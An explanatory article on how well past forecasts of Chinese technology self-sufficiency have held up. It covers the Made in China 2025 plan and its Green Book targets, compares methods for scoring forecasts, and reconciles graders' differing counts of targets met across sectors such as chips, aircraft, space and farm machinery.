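# How accurate have past forecasts of Chinese technology indigenization been?

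## What does indigenizing a technology mean, and who forecasts it?

Indigenization, in industrial policy, means replacing foreign technology with technology that a country's own firms own, make and can improve. That technology can originate abroad. *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a process in which Chinese firms may acquire foreign technology, absorb it and adapt it. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, traces China's pursuit of indigenization from a high-technology research programme of 1986, through a 2006 science plan that stressed "indigenous innovation", to Made in China 2025, the ten-year industrial plan of 2015. It describes the five-year plans of the 1980s and 1990s as unrealistic documents that planners abandoned halfway.

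When the 2015 plan came out, China imported 80% of its chips, 95% of its high-end control systems for machine tools, and nearly all its high-end hydraulic parts, seals and engines, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2015). Since then, officials, analysts and company chiefs have predicted when that dependence will end. Checking their predictions requires knowing what each forecaster meant by "self-sufficiency", which has at least four meanings.

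### Four things that go by one name

Indigenizing a technology can mean making a product domestically, making it in domestically owned firms, supplying those firms with domestic components and production tools, or matching the best foreign product. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next.

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner that COMAC, a Chinese state company, builds in China to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, but its components are largely Western. The Wire China (2025), a business magazine, quotes the aerospace consultant Richard Aboulafia, who told a US congressional commission that most of the equipment is effectively Western and that the engines "are simply imported in a box". Someone who forecast in 2015 that China would soon fly its own airliner was right or wrong depending on whether they meant a plane built in China, one built by a Chinese company, or one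 made from Chinese components.

It is just as common for production to move to China while ownership stays abroad. Boullenois and colleagues found that China cut its dependence on imports largely by pressing foreign firms to build factories there, for instance in memory chips and some medical devices. A memory chip from a foreign-owned plant in China counts toward self-sufficiency when it is measured by place of production but not when it is measured by ownership, so any self-sufficiency rate needs a note on whether it includes such plants. In farm machinery, domestic makers held 95% of the home market in 2025, but most high-end machines still came from abroad, according to *Made in China 2025*, a commentary by Mischer (2025) for the Berlin research institute MERICS.

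Chinese planners knew the difference. In the technical roadmap that followed the plan, they attached separate figures to each meaning.

| Meaning | What one counts | Example from the 2015 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Output inside China | Local chip output equal to 49% of home demand in 2020 |
| Ownership | Sales by Chinese firms | Chinese-brand industrial robots at 70% or more of the home market in 2025 |
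| Components and tools | Home-made share of the key parts | Home-made key robot parts at 70% of the home market in 2025 |
| Parity | Performance against foreign products | Robots' main technical measures level with foreign ones in 2025 |

Even so, the drafters were inconsistent. They specified that "Chinese-made" telecoms equipment excludes equipment from Taiwanese companies, but they gave no rule for chips made in foreign-owned factories. They were also generous in putting local chip output in 2015 at 41% of home demand, the same year that Wenhui Bao put the imported share of chips at 80%. They got 41% by dividing $48.3 billion of output by a Chinese market of $118 billion, and they divided the same $48.3 billion by the world market to get China's global share, so they cannot have subtracted exports first. A forecast that starts from 41% will look very different ten years on from one that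 starts from 20%, even if both describe the same factories.

### Made in China 2025 and the Green Book

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan on 8 May 2015. In the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) the diagnosis is that Chinese manufacturing is "large but not strong", with key technologies and high-end equipment highly dependent on foreign countries. The remedy has three steps: China joins the ranks of manufacturing powers by 2025, reaches the middle of those ranks by 2035, and leads by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Part of the idea came from Germany. CSIS's *Made in China 2025*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, traces it to the German "Industry 4.0" programme for computerised factories, though the Chinese version is much broader. It names ten sectors:

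- information technology, including chips
- machine tools and robots
- aircraft and space equipment
- ships and offshore equipment
- railway equipment
- energy-saving and electric vehicles
- power equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- medicines and medical devices

Despite its reputation, the plan contains few numbers about foreign technology. Its main table covers measures such as research spending (from 0.95% of manufacturers' revenue in 2015 to 1.68% in 2025), broadband coverage and energy use, but not market share. The exception is in a later box, where the State Council called for China to secure 40% of its "core basic components" and "key basic materials" by its own means in 2020, and 70% in 2025. According to The Wire China, such numbers are scarce because explicit production targets could have put China in breach of its World Trade Organization commitments.

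The numbers went instead into a second document, which the State Council had ordered before the plan came out. *"中国制造2025"路线图浮出水面 重点发展10大领域*, a Chinese news report from Huanqiu, says a cabinet meeting on 25 March 2015 decided to produce a "green book" to guide industrial upgrading and to adjust it on a rolling basis. The document appeared that October and is available in English translation as *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), by the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, which a vice premier chaired. People call the roadmap the Green Book after its cover.

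According to the foreword to the Chinese original, *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015), work began in mid-April 2015 and involved 48 academicians and more than 400 experts and company executives. The car group alone had 89 members. The organisers went through six drafts before taking the text to the committee's first meeting on 25 August. The committee called the result an advisory report and promised to revise it every two years. Revisions came out in 2017 and 2019, but the next did not appear until 2023. Because planners could change their figures in later editions, it is fairest to judge them by the 2015 edition.

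*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts over 250 specific targets in the Green Book. According to the paper, the Chinese government has described the Green Book as non-binding, but most observers treat it as semi-official because its targets are so specific and a vice premier, Ma Kai, publicly endorsed it.

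According to the same staff paper, the drafters generally started from forecasts of markets and technology. The telecoms chapter, for example, cites the International Telecommunication Union and the research firms Gartner and IDC. The paper adds that some figures, above all the plan's 70%, were then probably raised to fit political goals. This seems to have happened in the robot chapter. The drafters wanted Chinese brands to hold 50% of the robot market in 2020 and at least 70% in 2025, and domestically made key parts to hold 50% and then 70%. Selling robot arms and making their precision gears are separate businesses with different leaders, so a market model would be unlikely to give the same two numbers for both.

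### Targets, projections and predictions

A target is a figure that someone aims to reach. A projection is what follows if certain assumptions hold, for example that a market grows 8% a year. A prediction is what someone believes will happen.

The chip chapter of the Green Book contains both a projection and a target, and its projection for 2020 is well below its target. Under "requirements", the Green Book states that local output was "expected" to meet 49% of home demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. This projection was itself demanding, since output after 2020 would have to grow about 8% a year in a market growing 3.5%. Under "objectives", it sets a target of over 20% annual sales growth up to 2020. Growth of 20% a year would raise output from $48.3 billion in 2015 to about $120 billion in 2020, which would be 69% of the projected market rather than 49%. Output and sales may not be quite the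 same measure, but that would not explain a gap of this size.

Later writers have blurred these distinctions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' lobby, told the US Trade Representative that Made in China 2025 set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025. *A Scorecard for Made in China 2025* (2025), by the consultancy The Asia Group, applies the 70% to high-tech industries in general. The State Council's sentence covers components and materials. The components may well include chips, so the lobby's reading has some basis, but the sentence gives no separate figure for chips. Blaugher and colleagues also score the chip projections as goals, though they say so in a footnote.

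Who made a forecast matters because the same miss can mean different things. If the result is 50%, a planner who set a 70% target to get provincial governments moving may be content, but an analyst who told clients to expect 70% was wrong. The Asia Group cautions that the 2025 goals were "just plans, not reliable forecasts of certain success". That is fair, but the planners still bear some responsibility. Their telecoms chapter used "expected to reach" for figures listed as objectives, and many people in Beijing and Washington made decisions as if the numbers would come true.

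### Who makes the forecasts, and what they want believed

Planners have the clearest motive to forecast high. The Green Book's foreword states that the roadmap should steer companies, banks and investors towards the listed products, and a high forecast does this better than a cautious one. The drafters were also asking for money. The chip chapter recommends enlarging the state's chip investment fund or adding a second and third phase, and many of the drafters were academicians and executives whose institutes and firms stood to gain from such spending. Officials preferred to sound modest to foreigners. In Xinhua's *Regulator clarifies "Made in China 2025" plan after EU group criticism* (2017), the industry minister, Miao Wei, stresses equal treatment for domestic and foreign companies. In 2018 officials stopped using the "Made in China 2025" slogan in public, but the policies continued.

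Market analysts sell forecasts to companies and investors. They have little reason to flatter Beijing and some reason to be right, but they tend to extend the recent trend, and their clients prefer a single number to a range. They are also less independent of the planners than they look, because they supplied much of the Green Book's market data.

A company chief would like Chinese competitors to seem far behind when talking to shareholders, but close behind when talking to a government that might grant subsidies or tariffs. A chief with sales in China also has an interest in good relations with the Chinese government. In 2015 Klaus Kleinfeld, then head of the aluminium company Alcoa, told *China Daily* that his firm's growing presence in China was "aligned with" the plan. Anonymous survey answers may be franker. In the Rhodium survey, 62% of foreign firms expected their Chinese competitors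 to catch up within five to ten years. However, the firms' own lobby commissioned the study, and nobody can check the forecast before 2030.

Foreign officials paid the plan little attention at first. David Lin, who worked at the US consulate in Shanghai in 2015, told The Wire China that a colleague saw no investment opportunities in it and "kind of disregarded" it. Three years later, the US government's report justifying tariffs on China mentioned it 116 times. An official who wants tariffs or export controls has reason to present the threat as near, while one defending existing controls has reason to present them as effective. The same person may do both at different times. Missing a breakthrough is worse for intelligence services than a false alarm, which should bias their forecasts toward early dates.

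Academics outside China have less at stake in any one industry, and their reputations rarely depend on getting a date right. Forecasting platforms are websites such as Metaculus, where members of the public assign probabilities to possible outcomes and are scored once the outcome is known. Scoring rewards people for reporting what they believe, so they have little incentive to slant their forecasts. But most of them have no inside knowledge of Chinese chip plants and must rely on what analysts and officials have published.

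### Base rates and reference classes

To predict whether Chinese firms will make most of China's AI chips by 2030, or whether Chinese humanoid robots will be built with Chinese parts, a forecaster can study the firms, machines and budgets involved or check how often similar forecasts came true. That frequency is the base rate, and the similar past cases are the reference class. The usual advice is to start from the base rate and adjust it only as far as the details of the case justify, because those details make a persuasive story and usually come from someone with a stake in it.

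AI also has no ten-year-old target to check because, as Boullenois and colleagues point out, it was not one of the plan's original areas. A forecaster has to rely on the record in chips, cars, aircraft and other sectors. China continues to set new goals in some of these sectors, and the Congressional Research Service lists chips, robotics and aerospace among the fields in which the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, seeks further progress.

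The hard part is choosing the reference class. Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its goals in about half of the ten sectors, so a forecaster who uses all ten as the class starts near 50%. But they also find that the misses cluster in markets where a few strong incumbents guard specialised know-how, such as aircraft and chips. A forecaster who puts AI chips in that smaller class starts far lower, while one who thinks AI software is more like electric cars, a young industry without a settled leader, starts higher. A narrower class may fit better but holds fewer cases, and with only two or three cases a forecaster can easily pick the class that gives the answer they wanted.

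The Green Book's 250 targets do less to relieve this shortage than 250 independent forecasts would, because some targets depend on others. The roadmap has goals for lithography machines (the tools that print circuits onto silicon), other production equipment and the chips themselves. If Chinese firms cannot build the lithography machines, several of those goals fail together.

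## How can such a forecast be scored?

Compiling a base rate requires a rule for deciding which past forecasts came true, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose Chinese firms hold 20% of their home market for some machine, planners forecast 70% in ten years, and the firms reach 55%. The forecast was 15 percentage points too high, yet the firms nearly tripled their share. Four simple scores can describe such a result, and each leaves something out.

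### Hits, errors, progress and delays

The simplest score is hit or miss. A forecast is a hit if the outcome reaches the forecast figure by the forecast date, and otherwise it is a miss. The invented forecast is a miss, but it would also have been a miss if the firms had reached 69% or sold nothing. Overshooting doesn't affect the score either, so an outcome of 95% against a forecast of 80% is a hit, although the forecast was 15 points too low.

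The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. In the invented case it is 70 − 55 = +15 percentage points, which means the forecaster expected too much. Averaging signed errors shows whether a group of forecasters leans towards optimism or pessimism. But errors of +20 and −20 average to zero, so a group that is often badly wrong in both directions can appear accurate unless one also averages the errors without their signs. The signed error also doesn't account for the starting point. An error of +15 is a respectable result if the firms began at 20%, but a poor one if they began at 55% and made no progress.

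The progress ratio brings the starting point in:

progress ratio = (outcome − starting level) ÷ (forecast − starting level)

In the invented case, the ratio is (55 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the firms gained as much as forecast, 0 means no gain, and a negative number normally means they lost share. The ratio counts partial success, which is useful with official targets because planners often set them high on purpose. It doesn't show what caused the gain, since the firms might have gained the same share without any plan. It is also unstable when the forecast is close to the starting level, because the divisor is then small.

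For a milestone, such as a first delivery or a working prototype, the useful score is the slip ratio, which is the time the milestone took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the forecast date. The Green Book set 2020 as the date for completing a space station, and Blaugher and colleagues date the completion to 2022. Counted in whole years from 2015, the slip ratio is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4. The Green Book also set a 2025 target for China to make over 10,000 tonnes a year of high-quality graphene powder, a form of carbon in sheets one atom thick. Chinese producers reached that output by 2021, so the slip ratio is at most 0.6.

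The score depends heavily on which event counts as the milestone. China launched the station's core module in 2021, which gives a slip ratio of 1.2 if that module counts as a space station. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, US Army researchers Kott and Perconti (2018) describe a rule from an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a dated forecast as successful if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the forecast year. That amounts to a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Under this rule, the space station forecast passes if the core module is enough but fails if the station must be complete. The graphene forecast fails because it was too cautious.

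Milestones that nobody has reached yet are hard to score. A machine that planners forecast in 2015 for 2020, and that still does not exist at the end of 2026, has a slip ratio of at least 2.2. Dropping such cases from an average would understate the delays, because only the milestones that were reached would count.

### Why the Brier score rarely applies

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

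The Brier score needs probabilities, and forecasts about Chinese technology seldom include them. The Green Book gave figures and years for its targets but no odds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that most of the long-range forecasts he examined also lacked probabilities. Forecasters who indicated their confidence tended to use words such as "possibly" or "likely", which different people take to mean very different odds. Without stated probabilities, readers cannot tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence, or overconfident, having claimed 90%.

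One could assume that every forecaster was certain. Each hit would then score 0 and each miss 1, so the Brier score would equal the share of forecasts that missed, which adds nothing to a count of hits. Kott and Perconti did something close to this with their military forecasts. They rewrote hedged statements, such as that a technology might be possible by 2020 if research went well, as flat claims that it would be available by 2020. Expert judges could then give partial credit, from 0 through a half to 1. This makes hedged forecasts scorable, but it penalizes cautious forecasters as much as bold ones.

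### Wind turbines and farm machinery

Two of the Green Book's targets show how widely scores can differ. The first was for Chinese companies to hold 80% of the home market for new and renewable energy equipment, and for energy storage, by 2025. They already held far more than that in wind turbines. Windtech International, a trade magazine, reported Bloomberg New Energy Finance figures that put foreign manufacturers below 5% of the Chinese market in 2015. Recharge's 2015 article *Signs of uptick for foreign wind OEMs as China talks co-operation* put Western turbine makers at 1.7%.

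Chinese wind firms had met the 2025 target before the planners set it, so the target counts as a hit but an uninformative one. If their share has stayed near 95%, the signed error is 80 − 95 = −15 points, so the target was much too low as a prediction. The progress ratio has no sensible meaning here because the forecast is below the starting level, which makes the denominator −15.

A strict scorer might refuse to count even 2015 as a hit, and market-share figures could not settle the question. As Blaugher and colleagues render the target, the equipment also had to embody Chinese intellectual property, and they note that Chinese turbine makers won their market through joint ventures, foreign acquisitions and licences. Boullenois and colleagues add that turbine makers still buy the most advanced bearings and gearboxes from foreign suppliers.

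Planners wanted domestic makers to hold 95% of China's farm machinery market by 2025. Blaugher and colleagues cite China's industry association for a 90% share in 2016 and find the same share in 2023. The signed error is only +5 points, but the progress ratio is zero because the share did not change. The MERICS commentary puts the domestic share at 95% in 2025, which would mean the target was met. That would require a gain of five points in two years after no gain in seven, so it seems at least as likely that the two sources counted different things.

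| Case | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Hit? | Signed error | Progress ratio | Error if one had forecast no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 95% (2015) | 80% | 95%, if unchanged | Yes | −15 | No meaning | 0 |
| Farm machinery | 90% (2016) | 95% | 90% (2023) | No | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented case | 20% | 70% | 55% | No | +15 | 0.7 | −35 |

By signed error, the farm machinery forecast is three times as good as the invented one. By progress ratio it is far worse.

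The 90% also averages over very different machines. According to Boullenois and colleagues, domestic production supplied 96% of China's tractors of up to 100 horsepower in 2019, but only 17% of those of 200 horsepower or more. The Green Book had a separate target of 60% for high-end machines. Foreign brands still hold about 80% of that segment, so the target was about 40 points too high. The Green Book also called for the industry's output to reach 800 billion yuan by 2025, but revenue in 2024 was 260 billion. Output and revenue may differ somewhat, but not by a factor of three. This one sector therefore has one small error and two large ones, and they can't all be averaged because some are in percentage points and one is in yuan.

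### Beating the naive forecast

The last column of the table compares each forecast with a naive baseline, a prediction anyone could make without knowing the industry, such as that nothing changes or that the past trend continues. Muehlhauser explains that the comparison matters because a forecaster can be right almost every time by sticking to easy questions, for example by predicting that the world will hold more than 5 billion people in ten years. He found that past forecasting exercises rarely allowed such a comparison.

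For wind turbines and farm machinery, a forecast of "no change" would have been more accurate than the planners' forecast. In the hypothetical case, it would have been 35 points too low, so the planners' forecast, though also wrong, was much closer.

Shipbuilding shows how strong the trend version can be. Blaugher and colleagues report that China delivered 5% of the world's ships by tonnage in 1999, 36% in 2015 and 53% in 2024. A straight line through the first two figures rises by 1.9 points a year and reaches 53% in 2024, so a planner who forecast that figure in 2015 would have deserved no special credit. However, the line doesn't explain why China's share grew, and it would reach an implausible 100% by about 2048.

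There is also more than one way to continue a trend. Suppose that in the invented market the Chinese share had doubled from 10% to 20% in the decade before the forecast. Adding another ten points gives 30%, which is 25 points below the outcome. Doubling again gives 40%, which is 15 points below, an error as large as that of the planners' 70%. The scorer should choose the baseline before looking at the result, because the choice can determine whether the forecast beats the baseline.

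### What counts as the outcome

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome figure, and it is easy to choose one that measures something other than what was forecast. For example, Boullenois and colleagues report that in 2022 foreign firms held roughly 80% of China's market for CT scanners, while imports met only about 40% of demand, because many foreign firms build their scanners in China. A forecast of 60% self-sufficiency would therefore have been about right if production in foreign-owned factories counts, and about 40 points too high if it does not.

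The same slippage affects the farm machinery case. Boullenois and colleagues grade the 95% target "fully achieved", although they too put the share of demand met at about 90% in 2023. By another of their measures, imports of selected products fell from 7% of the market in 2016 to 3% in 2023, which means the domestic share rose from 93% to 97%. This gives a progress ratio of (97 − 93) ÷ (95 − 93) = 2, compared with zero on the other figures. Foreign-owned factories in China may explain part of the difference, since their machines don't count as imports.

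The solar figures have a similar problem. Blaugher and colleagues write that Chinese firms' domestic market share rose from 47% in 2015 to over 80%, but two paragraphs later they give the same 47% as China's share of world solar manufacturing. Only the first measure can be the starting level for a target about the home market.

Figures for wind and power equipment are easy to misread in the same way. Yicai Global's *Chinese Wind Turbine Makers Lead World's New Installed Capacity, BloombergNEF Says* reports that the proportion of Chinese makers' business done at home fell from 99% in 2024 to 93% in 2025. It fell because they were selling more abroad, so it doesn't show that foreign firms were winning back the Chinese market. In *中国电力装备制造业十年发展成效与展望*, a ten-year review of China's power equipment industry, 孙, 吕 and colleagues put localization across the whole supply chain above 90%. That figure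 covers parts as well as finished equipment, so it cannot be used to score a target for Chinese companies' market share.

When a forecast names a vague product class, two honest scorers can disagree without either making a mistake. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would exist by some date between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The Green Book's worst example is new materials, where the planners wanted 90% of "advanced basic materials" and 85% of "critical strategic materials" to be Chinese by 2025. These two classes cover everything from petrochemicals to special alloys, and both Blaugher and colleagues and Boullenois and colleagues declined to grade the targets. The graphene target in the same chapter is easier to check, though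 someone still has to decide which powder counts as high quality.

A score also depends on who reports the outcome. The 90% share for farm machinery in 2016 came from the makers' own association, which had reason to present the industry as strong. *中国制造业十大重点领域突破发展成效评估* (王, 尤 and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the whole plan for the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. Of 16 sub-industries, it judged that five had exceeded their task, two had completed it, eight had "basically" completed it and one had not. That is 15 hits out of 16 if "basically" counts as a hit, and 7 if it doesn't. One of the ten authors is 屈贤明 (Qu Xianming), and *Made in China 2025 roadmap updated* (Ma, 2018), a China Daily report, names an expert called Qu Xianming among those who drafted the revised roadmap. If they are the same person, as seems likely, someone who helped write the targets also helped judge whether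 they were met. The judgments could still be right, but a careful scorer would look for figures from customs records or buyers before relying on them.

### The forecasts that people remember

The last problem arises before scoring, in choosing which forecasts to collect. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate, but neither gives a base rate. Forecasts about China are selected in the same way. People quote confident claims that Chinese firms were decades behind once those firms have caught up, and they quote ambitious targets that came to nothing. Few have reason to mention that planners in 2015 expected Chinese firms to go on selling most of China's wind turbines. Collections of famous examples will therefore contain too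 many large errors, and the direction of those errors will depend on what the collector wanted to show.

The remedy is to set the rules for collecting forecasts before looking at outcomes. Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that forecast military technology for 2020, and took 81 statements from five sources, including a military adventure novel. But they had to leave out statements too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information", so their results apply only to forecasts specific enough to check.

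The Green Book comes close to a ready-made sample of official targets because it records dull goals along with bold ones, all on the same date. No equivalent exists for outside forecasts, which survive in press interviews, analysts' notes and testimony to governments. In those sources, a startling prediction is more likely to be printed and later found than a prediction of little change.

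## How many of the Made in China 2025 targets were met?

China met 14 (35%) of the 40 targets that Blaugher and colleagues reviewed for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2025. It missed 19 and had mixed results on five, and the other two were too broad to grade. Other graders report success rates of 60 to 70%, or even 86%, for what appears to be the same plan. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each grader counted.

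The 40 targets are a selection from the Green Book's 250 or more. Blaugher and colleagues looked at China's global market share and its number of leading firms, at the share of products and parts that came from domestic suppliers, and at whether China could make particular technologies at all. They graded each industry in its own table. Added together, the tables give this count:

| Industry | Targets | Met | Missed | Mixed | Unclear |
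|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine tools | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Farm machinery | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New materials | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Space | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ships | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rail | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electric cars | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power equipment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
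| Medicines and medical devices | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **40** | **14** | **19** | **5** | **2** |

Aircraft account for seven of the 19 misses, and those seven are not independent. COMAC delivered its first C919 three years late, so it had too few airliners to sell to reach the 10% market share target as well. Without aircraft, China met 14 of 33 targets, or 42%.

The same paper rates China's results higher by sector than by target, judging that China broadly met its goals in about half the sectors: electric cars, power equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space. Some of these ratings are generous. In ships, China met one target and had mixed results on two, and in medical devices it missed both targets for domestic supply. The official plan also combines space with aircraft in a single sector, where China met 4 of 12 targets. Reading "half the sectors" as "half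 the targets" would overstate the share of targets met by 15 percentage points.

### Milestones and market shares

Blaugher and colleagues label each target as localization, technology development or global market share. Two power equipment targets have a second label, and the table below counts them as localization. The table's last two rows group the same 40 targets by their wording.

| Type of target | Targets | Met | Missed | Mixed | Unclear |
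|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled localization | 18 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Labelled technology development | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled global market share | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| States a percentage share | 23 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| States anything else | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

China met only a sixth of the localization targets but half of the rest. The gap is wider than these figures show, because some targets are in odd categories. Selling 3 million Chinese electric cars is classed as global market share, the farm machinery industry's total output as localization, and a target for domestically made ship parts as technology development. The four "global market share" targets that China met are all counts of cars, firms or brands. China fully met none of the six targets in that category that state a percentage.

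China met 2 of the 23 targets that set a percentage share of a market, sales or parts. It met 12 of the 17 that set something else, such as a date, a train speed or a number of new drugs.

China did worse on share targets than on milestones and counts even within the same industries, so the gap is not only because share targets fell on harder industries. Robots, ships, rail and medicine each had both kinds of target. Across these four, China met all six milestones and counts but none of the seven share targets, though results on three of the seven were mixed. In rail, for example, trains run at 350 km/h on 17 lines, as planned, but the main manufacturer made 16% of its sales overseas, against a target of 40%.

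A single success is enough to meet a milestone, but a market-share target requires most buyers to switch suppliers while the old suppliers try to keep them. Market growth also makes unit targets easier to meet. Chinese firms passed the target of 3 million electric cars in 2021, four years early, during a boom in demand. Growth doesn't raise a firm's market share, and in rail it made the target of 40% foreign sales harder to reach, because the domestic network more than doubled between 2015 and 2023. Planners had also probably raised some share targets to match the plan's political figure of 70%, which gave them no reason to change milestones such as the date of a Moon mission.

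China met most of the Green Book's space targets on time, helped by favourable conditions. The targets were new rockets, global satellite coverage, lunar samples and a space station by 2020, and a landing on Mars by 2021. China flew the heavy-lift Long March 5, completed BeiDou, its rival to GPS, in June 2020, collected lunar samples the same year and put a rover on Mars in 2021. Only the space station was late, by two years. The government had opened the industry to private companies only in 2014, so state-owned enterprises did most of the work. The state set the dates, paid for the missions and was the main customer, so no foreign supplier could take the business. The dates probably came from missions already in preparation, which would make them closer to a project timetable than to a forecast.

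Even in space, the score depends on which targets are counted. The evidence for "global satellite coverage" is BeiDou, which provides positioning, but the target also covered observation and communication. The South China Morning Post's *China meets most targets in manufacturing plan* (2024) reports that a planned internet satellite constellation was behind schedule and that an asteroid mission had slipped from 2023 to 2025. Neither project is among the Commission's five space targets.

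### How firm is the count?

A stricter grader could reject two of the 14 targets counted as met. The robot target was for China to have one or two of the world's top five robot makers, and it was counted as met because of Kuka, a German company that the Chinese group Midea bought in 2016. The ship target was for more than five internationally renowned shipbuilders, and it was counted as met because five of the world's top ten were Chinese. Without these two, the rate falls to 12 of 40, or 30%.

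A lenient grader could instead exclude the two ungradable targets, and also the three chip targets because the Green Book gave its chip market figures as projections. The 95% target for farm machinery could move from mixed to hit, since Boullenois and colleagues grade it as fully achieved. Counting the other four mixed results as hits too, and so resolving every doubt in China's favour, gives 19 of 35, or 54%.

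The Commission's staff also left out some targets that Boullenois and colleagues graded. There are at least nine of these:

- fully achieved: mobile network equipment and power generating equipment
- partly achieved: servers, industrial software, industrial security products, aircraft parts and smart-car systems
- not achieved: chips for mobile phones, and energy-saving cars

Adding the omitted targets gives 16 met out of 49, or 33%, which hardly changes the overall rate but does change the results for individual industries. Electric cars have a perfect record in the Commission's table partly because it omits the missed target for energy-saving cars, which include efficient petrol models. The table also uses chips to represent all of information technology, so it leaves out telecoms. According to The Asia Group, Huawei and ZTE won more than 80% of base station orders from Chinese carriers,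 in line with the target for 2025. The two firms also had more than 40% of the world's telecom equipment revenue by 2020. The target for China's share of mobile network equipment abroad was 40% by 2025, so Chinese firms appear to have reached it early, though the two measures are not identical.

The two new materials targets remain ungraded, but there are data on one of the materials, carbon fibre. Blaugher and colleagues report that the domestic share of China's carbon fibre supply rose from 12.5% in 2015 to over 60% in 2023. If carbon fibre is typical, China missed the 85% target for critical strategic materials.

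### Why other graders got other numbers

The most favourable score comes from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the technology company Alibaba. In April 2024 it compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources. *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved* (2024), the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's summary of the investigation, reports that more than 86% of them had been achieved.

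Timing cannot explain why the newspaper's figure is so much higher than 35%. The newspaper graded the goals 19 months before the Commission did and expected more of them to be reached in the meantime, so a later count should have been even higher.

The mix of targets explains more. Many of the achievements the newspaper describes are things that Chinese companies "can now produce", such as servers, desktop processors and solid-state drives. These are milestones, which China also mostly met in the Commission's count. If China met 86% of 260 goals, it missed at most about 36. If those include all 19 of the Commission's misses, China must have met about 92% of the other 220. That is possible if most of the remaining goals are technical specifications, but the 86% would then be weak evidence about market share.

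The newspaper was also more lenient about deadlines and how fully a target had to be met. It lists the space station among the achieved goals, although China finished it two years late. It names new materials as the worst sector, with 75% achieved, which implies at least 75% in every other sector, whereas the Commission counts one of five targets met for machine tools and robots together.

The middle estimate comes from one scholar, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. *Looking at a decade of China's self-sufficiency drive* (2025), an article from the Chinese business school CKGSB, quotes her as saying that China has met 60 to 70% of the original targets, but she does not list which ones. She also says that some targets have "shifted into other goals", and allowing such shifts reduces the number of targets counted as missed.

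Bloomberg assessed China's position in 13 technologies in 2024 instead of counting targets. It found China leading the world in five (high-speed rail, graphene, drones, solar panels, and electric cars with their batteries), competitive in seven, and falling short only in commercial aircraft. According to Blaugher and colleagues, Bloomberg rated China competitive in chips because of its technical progress and its gains at the low end, even though it remained behind the leading edge. The Chinese firm DJI holds almost 70% of the world drone market, but China's lead in drones does not appear in a count of numerical targets because the Green Book set only vague goals for them.

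Senator Marco Rubio's staff, also writing in 2024, judged the sectors by global competitiveness and the size of China's industrial base, and found leadership or substantial progress in all of them except farm machinery. In 2025 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged them by self-sufficiency. It found that China led technologically in only three of the ten sectors (ships, electric cars and power equipment) and still relied heavily on foreign suppliers in the other seven. Both findings can be true, because a country can make a product in enormous quantities using foreign parts.

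The Wire China graded six sectors as successes, two as failures and two as undecided. It counted the machine tools and robots sector as a success, largely because the number of robots per factory worker in China rose 2,400% between 2015 and 2023. But that figure measures how many robots Chinese factories use, and Japanese robots raise it as much as Chinese ones.

Boullenois and colleagues avoided a single grade. They rated each sector strong, mixed or weak on four outcomes, mostly with data up to 2023:

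- **Import dependence.** They counted the customs categories in which China imports more than twice as much as it exports. Fewer than 10% of categories is strong and more than 30% is weak.
- **Dependence on foreign firms.** A sector is strong if it is fully self-sufficient and weak if it needs foreign firms for most high-tech inputs. Foreign-owned factories in China count as foreign here.
- **Technological leadership.** The rating depends on how many of the field's most advanced technologies Chinese companies lead in, judged from interviews and industry reports.
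- **Global competitiveness.** Strong means over 20% of world exports and at least one company in the global top ten.

Only rail and power equipment are strong on all four outcomes. Rail does better here than in the Commission's count, where its missed target for foreign sales makes up half of its result. Farm machinery is strong on the first two outcomes although it met none of the Commission's three targets, because Rhodium gave weight to cheap machines and the Commission's staff gave weight to expensive ones. Cars are mixed on all four because Rhodium included petrol cars.

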